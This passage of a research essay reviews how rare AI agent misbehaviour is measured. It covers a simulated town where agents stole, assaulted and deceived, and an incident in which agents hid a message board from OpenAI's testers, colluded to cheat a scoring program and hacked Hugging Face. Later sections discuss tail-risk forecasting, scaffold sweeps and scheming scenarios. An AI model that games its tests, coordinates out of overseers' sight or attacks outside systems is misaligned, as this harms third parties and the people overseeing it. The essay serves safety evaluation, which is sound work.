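The company Emergence AI ran a much more elaborate experiment on group effects. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. Agents had more than 120 tools, kept lasting memories, could vote on new laws and had to maintain their energy or die. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but agents had tools for stealing, punching and setting fires. Four towns each ran all ten agents on a single model, with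 a different model in each town, and the fifth town mixed the four models.

The towns turned out differently. All ten Claude agents survived and committed no theft, violence or arson. Gizmodo reported 183 crimes in the all-Grok town, where every agent was dead within four days. All the agents in the all-Gemini town survived, but crimes accumulated throughout. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes but did not survive.

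The mixed town lets us compare how often each model broke the rules among copies of itself and among other models.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Violations per 100 actions, single-model town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The largest change was for the better. Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as in their own. If every model had kept its rate from its single-model town, the mixed town would have had about 385 violations. It had 237, and two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of them. So the single-model results overpredicted the crime in the mixed town, though they correctly identified Gemini as the main source. (Press reports give 352 crimes for the mixed town. They may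 use a different count or describe a different run, since the company ran each set-up several times.)

Akkil and colleagues emphasise the opposite change, arguing that safe agents can pick up bad norms from the agents around them. They cite the Claude agents, which broke no explicit rules in their own town but committed three violations in the mixed one. In *What can five chaotic virtual societies teach us about AI procurement risk?*, Copeland goes further and writes that these agents adopted coercion, intimidation and theft.

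The numbers are too small to support this. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions, including three violations (two thefts and an assault), all by one agent, Kade. None of the other eleven Claude agents across the two towns broke a rule. Even if the company of other models had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the only Claude agent to break a rule was in the mixed town. Copeland may be partly right about intimidation, since the count excludes it and Akkil and colleagues have not yet measured coercion systematically.

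Akkil and colleagues even found the opposite for deception, with fewer confirmed cases per Claude agent in the mixed town than in the all-Claude town. They confirmed 18 cases in the all-Claude town, mostly by agents that asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none left. At that rate, the two Claude agents in the mixed town would have produced three or four cases, but none of the 12 cases confirmed there was by a Claude agent. They warn that their method misses some cases, so the true number may not be zero.

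No agent in any of the towns left a successor, so none of this was selection as biologists would define it, but deaths did change the mix of agents. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the agents may have restrained one another, while Copeland attributes the plateau to the deaths of seven of the ten agents. If the worst offenders were among the dead, crime could have fallen without any survivor changing its behaviour.

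The experiment therefore gives some evidence, mainly from Grok, that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours, but little evidence that bad behaviour spreads to well-behaved agents. The company reports figures from one representative run per town and cautions that they illustrate what can happen and do not establish causes. It would need to rerun the mixed town many times, with different numbers of each model, to separate the influence of neighbours from chance.

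### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, unwanted behaviour spread among hundreds of agents outside a simulation. During an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software, agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

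Starting on 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models. It intended them to work in complete isolation from one another. That evening one agent set up an unauthorised message board, and more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them were working together on ways to cheat the program that scored the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how that program worked.

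The attack began on 11 July. After one agent found a way in and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds switched from other projects to the attack. At its height, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. About 700 took part in all.

#### Why this was contagion

The incident involved no selection among agents. OpenAI decided how many agents to launch and when, and an agent did not gain copies by joining the board or the attack. The founder named a later agent as its successor and passed on its research, which resembles inheritance, but OpenAI had launched that agent to do its own task and would have done so without the board.

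Some agents even volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. If OpenAI had copied only the agents with the highest test scores, these volunteers would have left fewer copies than agents that used the information without taking the risk.

A common cause explains part of what happened. Flaws in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and mostly agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and so discovered that other agents were running nearby. They began looking before they had any contact with each other. A second board, which Wijk and colleagues report was founded by agents about five hours before the main one but used far less, supports this explanation. It shows that agents running on the same few models and facing the same sort of impossible task had the idea of setting up a board more than once.

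Hundreds of agents attacked the same company within hours, which the impossible tasks do not explain. This began only after the method appeared on the board, and agents that OpenAI launched in later batches joined soon after finding it. The agents' written reasoning also suggests contagion. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Some also recruited others, putting considerable pressure on agents with little of their budget left.

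The investigators analysed only agents that had used the board, so we do not know whether any agent with an impossible task attacked Hugging Face without having seen the board. The evidence for contagion is therefore the order of events and what the agents wrote. This evidence is strong, but the investigators had only six days at OpenAI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the figure of 90% is an estimate.

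#### What a test of one agent could have found

Of the two steps in the incident, founding a board was by far the rarer. The investigators mention a few boards among tens of thousands of agents, so the rate was perhaps one in 10,000, and a test of 1,000 agents would probably have missed it. A test that ran each agent alone would always have missed it, because the agent would have found nobody to write to.

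Joining was common, at least among agents that had found the board, so a tester who showed an agent a similar board with an attack in progress would not have needed many runs to see it join. At a joining rate of 90%, two runs would give a 99% chance of seeing this at least once.

The 90% may not apply to all of OpenAI's agents. Most agents on the board had impossible tasks and had already looked for a way to cheat. An agent with a solvable task might have ignored the board. As a cautious estimate, we can suppose that OpenAI launched 100,000 agents and only the 700 that joined the attack would ever have done so. The rate would then be 0.7%, and the tester would need about 430 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one agent join. AISI's follow-up tests on Mythos 5 were about that size.

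Propensity tests on a few agents picked at random would therefore very likely have found some that were willing to follow an organiser, but probably not one that organised hundreds of others. They would not have predicted that a board would appear, or that one agent would become so influential. The founder's successor sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

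The test would also have had to resemble the real situation closely. An agent that reads three messages from strangers may behave differently from one that finds hundreds of agents already at work, a long list of results and a recruiter asking for help. The agents came across messages from other agents that the people running the test had not expected, as also happened in AISI's July exercise.

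## How well would sampling the tail of a model's behaviour work?

By the rule of three, showing that a behaviour is rarer than one in a million takes about three million runs in which it never occurs. Tail-propensity sampling is a way to estimate very low rates with fewer runs. Researchers either extrapolate from the test inputs that came closest to causing the behaviour, or sample from a version of the model that misbehaves more often and correct for the difference.

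### Elicitation probability

The same input can produce a harmful behaviour on some runs and not others, so a single run can miss it. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that one output sampled for it shows the behaviour. Suppose a tester gives the inbox agent the same instructions, notes and messages 10,000 times, and it deletes a complaint three times. The elicitation probability is then about 0.03%, and a tester who ran this input once would almost certainly see no deletion.

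In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single answer fails to reveal a small probability of this kind. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they generated one answer by taking the most likely word at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers in the ordinary way.

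| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B's figure of three-quarters therefore means that for most requests the chance of a harmful answer was small but not zero, not that the model complies with three-quarters of harmful requests. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more with over 1,000.

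A behaviour can be rare in a deployment because every input has a tiny elicitation probability, as in population A, or because a few inputs have a high one, as in population B. If we count an agent's prompt and stored notes as part of the input, those few inputs are the bad variants. Sampling one input many times can measure even a tiny elicitation probability, but only for that input. To forecast the highest elicitation probability among many inputs, a tester has to assume something about how these probabilities vary.

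### Extrapolating from the worst test inputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes such an assumption and uses it to forecast a model's behaviour on the worst of many inputs from its behaviour on the worst of a few. The method has four steps.

1. Draw a test set, say 1,000 inputs, from the same source as the inputs that the model will meet in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each input and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
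3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring higher.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of inputs in the deployment.

The score rises with p, and it has no upper limit even though p cannot exceed 100%, so a forecast never ends up above 100%. If S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ, the fitted line is

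ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one input in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. The highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of inputs above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises.

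Suppose a tester collects 1,000 customers' prompts for the inbox agent and estimates how likely each is to make the agent delete a complaint on a busy afternoon. The highest probability is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. If the fitted line passes through both points, a is about −8 and b about −22.4, and the tester can fill in the rest of this table.

| Number of prompts | Score that one prompt in that number exceeds | Elicitation probability |
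|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

So a tester who saw no prompt with a deletion rate above 0.1% would still forecast a rate of around 2% for the worst of 100,000 prompts. The true worst rate could easily be somewhat higher, since the highest of n values exceeds the one-in-n level about 63% of the time.

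### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, began with requests for harmful instructions. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances, then split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the deployment.

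Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the share was 86%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

The second set of tests is closer to the argument about populations, because the forecast was for the worst of many variants of a model. The researchers made the variants by generating 100,000 system prompts, which told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assist in fields such as sales or medicine and gave it various personalities. Under each prompt, the model answered questions with two options, one of them misaligned. The questions covered power-seeking, self-preservation (avoiding being taken offline) and self-exfiltration (moving its weights or important information elsewhere).

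Jones and colleagues report average errors on a logarithmic scale. The next table converts them into the factor by which a typical forecast missed.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: highest probability for any request | 50 | 250 |
| Harmful instructions: share of requests above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
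| Harmful instructions: chance of at least one harmful output | 20 | 320 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability under any system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts under which the model prefers the misaligned option | 11 | 13,000 |

The factor of 50 in the first row is consistent with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten only if the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of those misses probably don't matter, because some of the outputs were so unlikely that nobody would ever see them. The average absolute error was below two percentage points.

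The typical error for system prompts was as low as a factor of 1.1 partly because some questions were easy to forecast. On these, a prompt in the test set had already made the model choose the misaligned option more than half the time. On the other questions, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. That is still a good result, but the questions were synthetic, and the researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

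The forecasts helped less with deciding how to spend a testing budget. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who could spend a fixed budget on many test requests from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, while always giving the more common answer would have been right in 54%. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the highest probability the tester would find with one option was more than a hundred times that with the other.

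None of the simulated deployments was more than about a thousand times larger than its test set. Forecasting from 1,000 test inputs to a billion deployment inputs would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method could reach that far, since the extrapolation is only a little longer on a logarithmic scale, but they could not check this because it would take too many queries. They also drew the test and deployment inputs from the same source, and did not test how much the forecasts would suffer in real use, where people adapt their requests to the model and use it in new settings.

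### When the forecasts are too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show mathematically why this method overestimates more often than it underestimates. Overestimating is the better of the two errors for a safety test. The bias arises because the ten highest scores in a test depend partly on luck. When a tester extends a line through ten scattered points, errors in the slope do not cancel out, and the forecast is too high on average even if the true relation is straight. The bias grows as the line is extended further. If the figures in the inbox table were exactly right, a forecast from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 would correspond on average to a deletion rate of about 5%, instead of 2.1%.

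The bias gives no protection when the test set lacks a rare kind of input altogether. Suppose a share ε of all inputs belongs to this kind. The chance that a test of m inputs contains none of them while a deployment of N inputs contains at least one is

(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

In the inbox example, one agent in a million had the bad line in its notes. If we test 1,000 agents and ten million are in use, there is a 99.9% chance that the test includes no bad agents even though at least one is in use. The bad agents misbehaved in 10% of their tasks and the others in one task per million. A forecast based on the others would put the worst agent's rate close to one in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 100,000.

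Schwarzer and Niekum point out that recalibrating the forecast or fitting a more flexible curve would not fix this, because the test contains no information about the missing inputs. Anthropic's pre-release testing had the same kind of gap, so extrapolating from the inputs it tested would probably not have revealed the 80% rate it found when it recreated one of its incidents.

A forecast also depends on the shape of the tail, which differs between behaviours. Schwarzer and Niekum scored hundreds of thousands of real chatbot conversations on features such as the length and toxicity of the answers, then used 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. On average, the forecasts were too high for four of the five scores and too low for the other. At least three of the overestimates probably occurred because the scores had a natural ceiling and the extrapolated line went past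 it. These features are not misbehaviour in themselves, so the result does not show whether forecasts for an agent that deletes complaints would be too high or too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures become easier to forecast. In their main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and a few of the prompts were attacks that the test set usually lacked. In one illustrative case, the forecast before training put the highest chance of a leak at about 35%, when it was about 93%. In the main runs, training cut the squared error of the forecasts roughly 60-fold. With a larger model, it cut the error only about 1.4-fold across three runs.

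Without restrictions, this training often made the model more predictable by making it worse, so the researchers had to block changes that raised the risk. They tested it on new passwords, but with the same kinds of attack as in training. The experiment therefore shows that a developer who knows about a rare kind of failure can make it easier to forecast, but it gives no evidence about kinds the developer has not thought of.

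### Sampling from a version that misbehaves more often

Extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for every test input, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample outputs from the copy, and weight each output to correct for the alteration.

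Write P(x) for the chance that the original model produces output x, and Q(x) for the chance that the altered copy does. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge finds the output harmful and 0 if not. From k outputs of the altered copy, the estimate of the original model's elicitation probability is

p̂ = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Suppose the original inbox agent deletes a complaint once in 10,000 runs and the altered copy does so in half of its runs. Each deletion is typically 5,000 times as likely under the altered copy, so the tester gives it a weight of 1/5,000. In 1,000 runs the copy deletes about 500 complaints. Their weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives about one in 10,000, the original agent's actual rate. The tester also has about 500 examples to learn from, whereas 1,000 runs of the original agent would most likely have produced none.

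The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce everything the original can. It is precise only if the copy misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the original mostly deletes complaints by setting up a filter and the copy deletes them one by one, the copy will rarely set up a filter. Most sets of runs would then give an estimate that is too low, and a few would give one that is far too high. For this reason, Angell and colleagues picked the settings that made the altered copy's outputs most like the original's own harmful outputs.

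In their tests, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using ten to twenty times fewer. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The researchers also tried it on flattery and invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each, and it saved more samples when the behaviour was rarer.

But the comparison with ordinary sampling works only down to a certain rate. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers is expected to contain one harmful answer, which provides only a rough check. The researchers left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are far smaller, down to about five in a trillion, too small for any ordinary sample to confirm.

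Their most useful finding for the argument about populations is that small changes in wording often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one input may therefore be a poor guide even to very similar inputs.

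Angell and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They estimated the probabilities for 30% of the reworded requests and used them to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a request above a given risk. The predictions were accurate, but the test inputs resembled the deployment inputs very closely. Each request had 25 versions, so the random split would have put versions of nearly every request in both groups.

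Importance sampling requires the model's weights, so most outsiders cannot use it on closed models. The tests covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering.

### Methods for even rarer outputs

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrow a method that physicists use to simulate rare events in molecules. They take a text the model wrote, cut it at some point and let the model write a new ending. They are more likely to keep the new text if it is closer to the rare kind they want. Repeating this many times produces increasingly unusual texts. They run the process with several strengths of preference for the rare kind, then combine the results with weights to estimate how often the unmodified model would produce such texts.

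Dorman and colleagues tested a method for sampling rare outputs on a tiny model that writes children's stories. They looked for stories that were very hard to read or had unusually high or low probability. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study texts that the model would produce about once in a hundred trillion attempts. At a billion attempts a day, such a text would turn up about once in 270 years. For a single prompt, a method like this can in principle reach rarer outputs than most testers would need. The team chose a small model because the calculations are demanding, and they say applying them to the largest models will need contributions from many experts.

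*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it to test closed models. The method searches for unusual prompts, whereas Dorman and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and search for unusual outputs. It starts with a random source of prompts, each built from 40 tokens in the vocabulary of a small second model, and then narrows the search in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used it to test how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes more than 6,000 tokens in response to one prompt.

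1. They sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest responses, which were over 492 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to these prompts and kept only changes that left the response above 492 tokens, until they had 1,000 again. The longest tenth of these had responses over 1,022 tokens.
3. They repeated this, and the longest tenth now had responses over 2,243 tokens.
4. They repeated it once more, and about 23% of the final 1,000 prompts had responses over 6,000 tokens.

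The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about one in 4,300. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of ordinary samples would be expected to find about one such response. In four cases where the researchers checked the method against ordinary sampling, the average of five runs agreed with the ordinary sampling result. They don't claim that the method is accurate at much lower probabilities.

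The estimates depend heavily on where the prompts come from. When Eshra and colleagues replaced the second model with another, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. They warn that their figures do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real deployments. They also mention an OpenAI method that simulates realistic conversations, which is closer to real use but cannot measure the rate of very rare behaviour. A tester therefore has to choose between realistic inputs and precise estimates of very low rates.

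Both methods need a way to measure how close an output is to the target. Length and readability can be measured this way. If the target is 6,000 tokens, for example, a response of 2,000 tokens is partway there. Progress towards deleting a complaint is harder to measure. A tester could perhaps count how many ordinary messages an agent deletes, or ask a judge how close the agent came to deleting a complaint. These measures would help only if near misses lead to the behaviour, which neither paper tests for misbehaviour by agents.

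### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

When harmful outputs are rare, the judge's errors can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand and never misses a harmful one. The table shows what a tester would find in a million outputs.

| True rate | Real cases | False alarms | Share of flagged outputs that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 990 | 91% |
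| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If the true rate were one in a million, the tester would report about one in a thousand. Collecting more outputs would not correct this error, because real cases and false alarms would increase in the same proportion.

These errors also affect extrapolation. In the inbox example, the highest elicitation probability was 0.1% and the tenth highest was 0.01%. With this judge, even a prompt that never leads to a deletion would appear to lead to one 0.1% of the time. The ten highest scores would mostly come from the prompts on which the judge made the most mistakes, so the line would forecast the judge's worst errors instead of the agent's.

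Importance sampling is even more sensitive to false alarms than the table suggests. In the example with the altered inbox agent, the 500 real deletions had a combined weight of 0.1. The altered copy produces harmless outputs half as often as the original, so each harmless output has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 480. If the judge wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless outputs on average, about 39% of tests with 500 harmless outputs would have at least one false alarm.

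Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but do not report how often. Their repeated-sampling results suggest that the rate was low. If their judge had wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have had at least one answer flagged, even with a perfectly safe model. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% did, so if the judge's mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of this model's answers. Refusals are probably easy to recognise, and the error rate could well be higher for models that answer more ambiguously.

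Jones and colleagues avoided the problem in most of their tests by not using a judge. They picked one harmful sentence and calculated the model's probability of writing it. This calculation is exact and takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled outputs and searched them for a keyword. This catches more wordings, but it would also count a refusal that includes the keyword.

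People can also check what the judge flags, since reading 1,000 short answers to find one real case is tedious but possible. A second judge with the same error rate would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about one if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. But two language models may well misread the same outputs, and the second would then remove far fewer. For some behaviours, a program can read the result from a log, as in PropensityBench when an agent calls a forbidden tool. The inbox agent's log would record every deletion, but someone would still have to decide whether each deleted message was a complaint.

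### Short answers and long agent runs

Nearly all these results concern a single answer to a single prompt, and many concern one sentence or a choice between two options. Agents work through long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, and the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each took at least ten hours. Sampling 10,000 runs of that length would take more than 11 years of agent time, though a developer could run many in parallel. If importance sampling reduced the number of runs needed by as much as it did for short answers, 500 to 1,000 might be enough, which is not much more than the 200 to 500 runs per model in AISI's follow-up tests.

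It is doubtful that the saving would carry over. Angell and colleagues described how to extend their estimate to conversations, by multiplying the ratios of P to Q for every turn and simulating the user's replies, but they did not test this. A product of many ratios can vary widely. Suppose the ratio for a single token typically differs from its average by 5%, independently of the ratios for other tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 150 in either direction. A few runs with very large weights would then determine the estimate, so a different set of runs could give a very different result.

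A tester could limit this by using the altered copy for only part of each run. That would work best if the tester knew when agents decide to misbehave. AISI knew this when it replayed the moment before an agent submitted its malicious code, but only because the incident had already happened.

### Starting frequency and fitness

A tail estimate can supply some of the numbers in the selection equations. For example, the forecast share of system prompts under which a model prefers a misaligned option estimates q, the starting share of a bad variant. Typical forecasts of this share were off by a factor of about 11, but an error of that size matters little if the variant has a large advantage. At a relative fitness of 2, it shifts the predicted date at which the variant becomes common by three or four generations. At a relative fitness of 1.1, the shift is about 25 generations, out of the roughly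 145 that a variant starting at one in a million takes to become common.

The difference between those two values of relative fitness matters much more, and no amount of output sampling will reveal it. An elicitation probability measures how often an agent deletes complaints, not whether managers copy the agents that do. Two variants with identical deletion rates can be copied at very different rates if one of them also finds lost invoices. Estimating fitness requires observing what people or agents copy, or at least testing variants against the criteria the copiers use.

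Selection also breaks the assumption behind Jones and colleagues' extrapolation, which is that further inputs will come from the same source. Managers change that source when they copy some prompts and drop others. In the inbox example, the average deletion rate over all prompts might be well below 0.01%, and a forecast for a larger deployment would leave that average unchanged. If managers then copied the worst of 100,000 prompts until everyone used it, the average would rise to about 2%.

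The forecast for the worst prompt is still useful here, because selection among those 100,000 prompts cannot raise the average rate above the worst prompt's 2%. A developer who can tolerate 2% would have less reason to worry about which prompts spread. The average could still exceed 2% if agents or customers rewrite the prompts they copy, or if the test missed a rare kind of prompt with a much higher rate.

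Sampling a single variant heavily could also help to estimate how often a bad variant arises. Each time an inbox agent updates its notes, there is some chance that it writes the line about empty inboxes. This elicitation probability determines how long it takes for a new carrier to appear in a population. Importance sampling might measure it even at one in ten million, where ordinary sampling would need tens of millions of updates. Updating notes is a short task, so the difficulty with long runs would be smaller. But the tester would have to know which line to look for, or have a judge that recognises harmful lines in general and almost never flags a harmless one.

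## How well would testing many prompts and scaffolds work?

A variant sweep runs the same test on many variants of an agent. It can find a variant whose notes or tools make it misbehave, which sampling a different variant many times cannot do. Choosing which variants to include is difficult because there are always far more than anyone can run.

### How to design a sweep

The tester first lists the factors that could matter. For the inbox agent, these might be the manager's instructions, the skill files, the stored notes, the tools, the scaffold and the fine-tuned version of the model. The tester then picks a few options for each, such as five sets of instructions and five sets of notes.

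Six factors with five levels each give 5⁶, or 15,625, variants. At ten runs per variant and ten minutes per run, testing them all would take about three years of agent time. A developer could run the tests in parallel, but each extra five-level factor multiplies the agent time by five. Five sets of instructions would also be a very small sample if ten thousand firms each write their own.

Statisticians have designs that need far fewer combinations. In this example, 25 carefully chosen variants can include every pairing of levels from any two factors, and 125 can include every combination from any three. If the agent deletes complaints only when it has a particular line in its notes and a particular deletion tool, one of the 25 variants will have both. But if the behaviour needs particular levels of four factors, the 125 variants have only a 20% chance of including that combination.

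Each variant also needs several runs, and the worst result in a large sweep is partly due to chance. Suppose each of 100 variants deletes complaints in 10% of runs, and the tester runs each one ten times. There is a 72% chance that at least one will delete complaints in four or more of its ten runs, making its rate look at least four times as high as it is. The tester can correct for this by rerunning the worst-looking variants and estimating their rates from the new runs only.

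The results can show how much of the variation comes from the model, from the rest of the set-up, and from chance. The formula for this extends the earlier split into variation between and within variants, with pᵢ again the rate of variant i and p̄ the average rate. If every model has the same number of variants, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = V(model) + V(variant) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

V(model) is the variance of the models' average rates. V(variant) is the variance of the rates among variants of the same model, averaged over the models. The last term is due to chance.

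Suppose two models have four variants each. Every variant of the first model deletes complaints in 10% of runs. Three variants of the second model never delete complaints, and the fourth deletes them in 40% of runs. Both models average 10%, so V(model) is zero. V(variant) is 0.015 and chance accounts for 0.075, so differences between variants explain only 17% of the variance. But if managers copied the second model's fourth variant until everyone used it, the population's rate would be 40%. The highest rates in a sweep therefore matter more for the argument about populations than the shares of variance do.

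### What sweeps have found

A small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on their own and inside three scaffolds. The tests measured bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user, and whether the models refused the right requests. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. Another added a critic, the same model with different instructions. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, had the model answer them separately, and combined the answers.

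Across 60,112 scored answers, the models answered safely 75.9% of the time on their own, 75.1% with the tools and 75.0% with the critic. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

On the flattery test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. The average rose by just 0.4 points, so a tester who looked only at the average would have missed both changes.

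The way safety was measured probably caused part of the drop under map-reduce. Most questions were multiple-choice, but the smaller questions almost never included the answer options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing the same questions from multiple-choice to open-ended moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the models' behaviour may have changed less than their scores did.

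The small effect of the tool-using scaffold is also weak evidence about real agents. The models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs with that scaffold, and none of the tests gave them long tasks or real power to do harm. Gringras cites a study in which Yin and colleagues tested embodied agents, such as robots, on 750 tasks and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

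#### Two small sweeps

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* reports a much smaller sweep of three models and four "scaffolds", which were different system prompts. Each combination answered 15 questions about medicine, law or technology, for a total of 180 transcripts. Two people scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer, without knowing which prompt the model had received. The main comparison used the 12 questions that left out information the model needed.

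A prompt that asked for this kind of help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four prompts. Llama-4-Scout averaged 1.25 with the plain prompt, its highest result, and only 0.50 with the prompt that asked for help, but the differences between its four averages were not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

The result for Claude is too large to be chance. The null results are harder to interpret, because with 12 answers per combination the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If a prompt made a model misbehave in 20% of its answers, there would be a 7% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 12. The study measured a helpful behaviour, so it shows that a prompt's effect can depend on the model, but not how much prompts change the rate of harmful acts.

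*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a test of agents that handle customers' requests. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's success rate by up to 26.7 percentage points and changed the models' ranking. But each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each, so the largest shift was a difference of four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant.

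Scaffolds explained 2.9% of the variance in this sweep, and models explained 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues cautiously conclude that the scaffold mattered more than the model on this benchmark. Even that may be too strong, because with 180 results, chance alone could make the four scaffolds appear to explain about 1.7% of the variance and the three models about 1.1%.

Their own benchmark, in which agents collect and clean trade data, gives a better reason to include scaffolds in a sweep. When the scaffold made all the important decisions, seven models submitted identical data. When the models had to make those decisions themselves, their scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 1. Testing only with the first scaffold would have hidden these differences. Repeated runs also matter. In 30 runs of one task with the same scaffold, GPT-4o succeeded 14 times and failed 16 times, depending on whether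 it changed a wrong page number in its requests.

#### Prompts that make agents scheme

*SchemeArena* comes closest to a sweep for serious misbehaviour. Each of its 400 scenarios gives an agent a harmless task that it can finish honestly. *SchemeArena* varied four factors: whether the prompt gave the agent a long-term goal such as keeping itself in use, whether it put the agent under pressure, how much it hinted at ways to pursue the goal, and whether it mentioned monitoring. It tested five models from 2024 and 2025.

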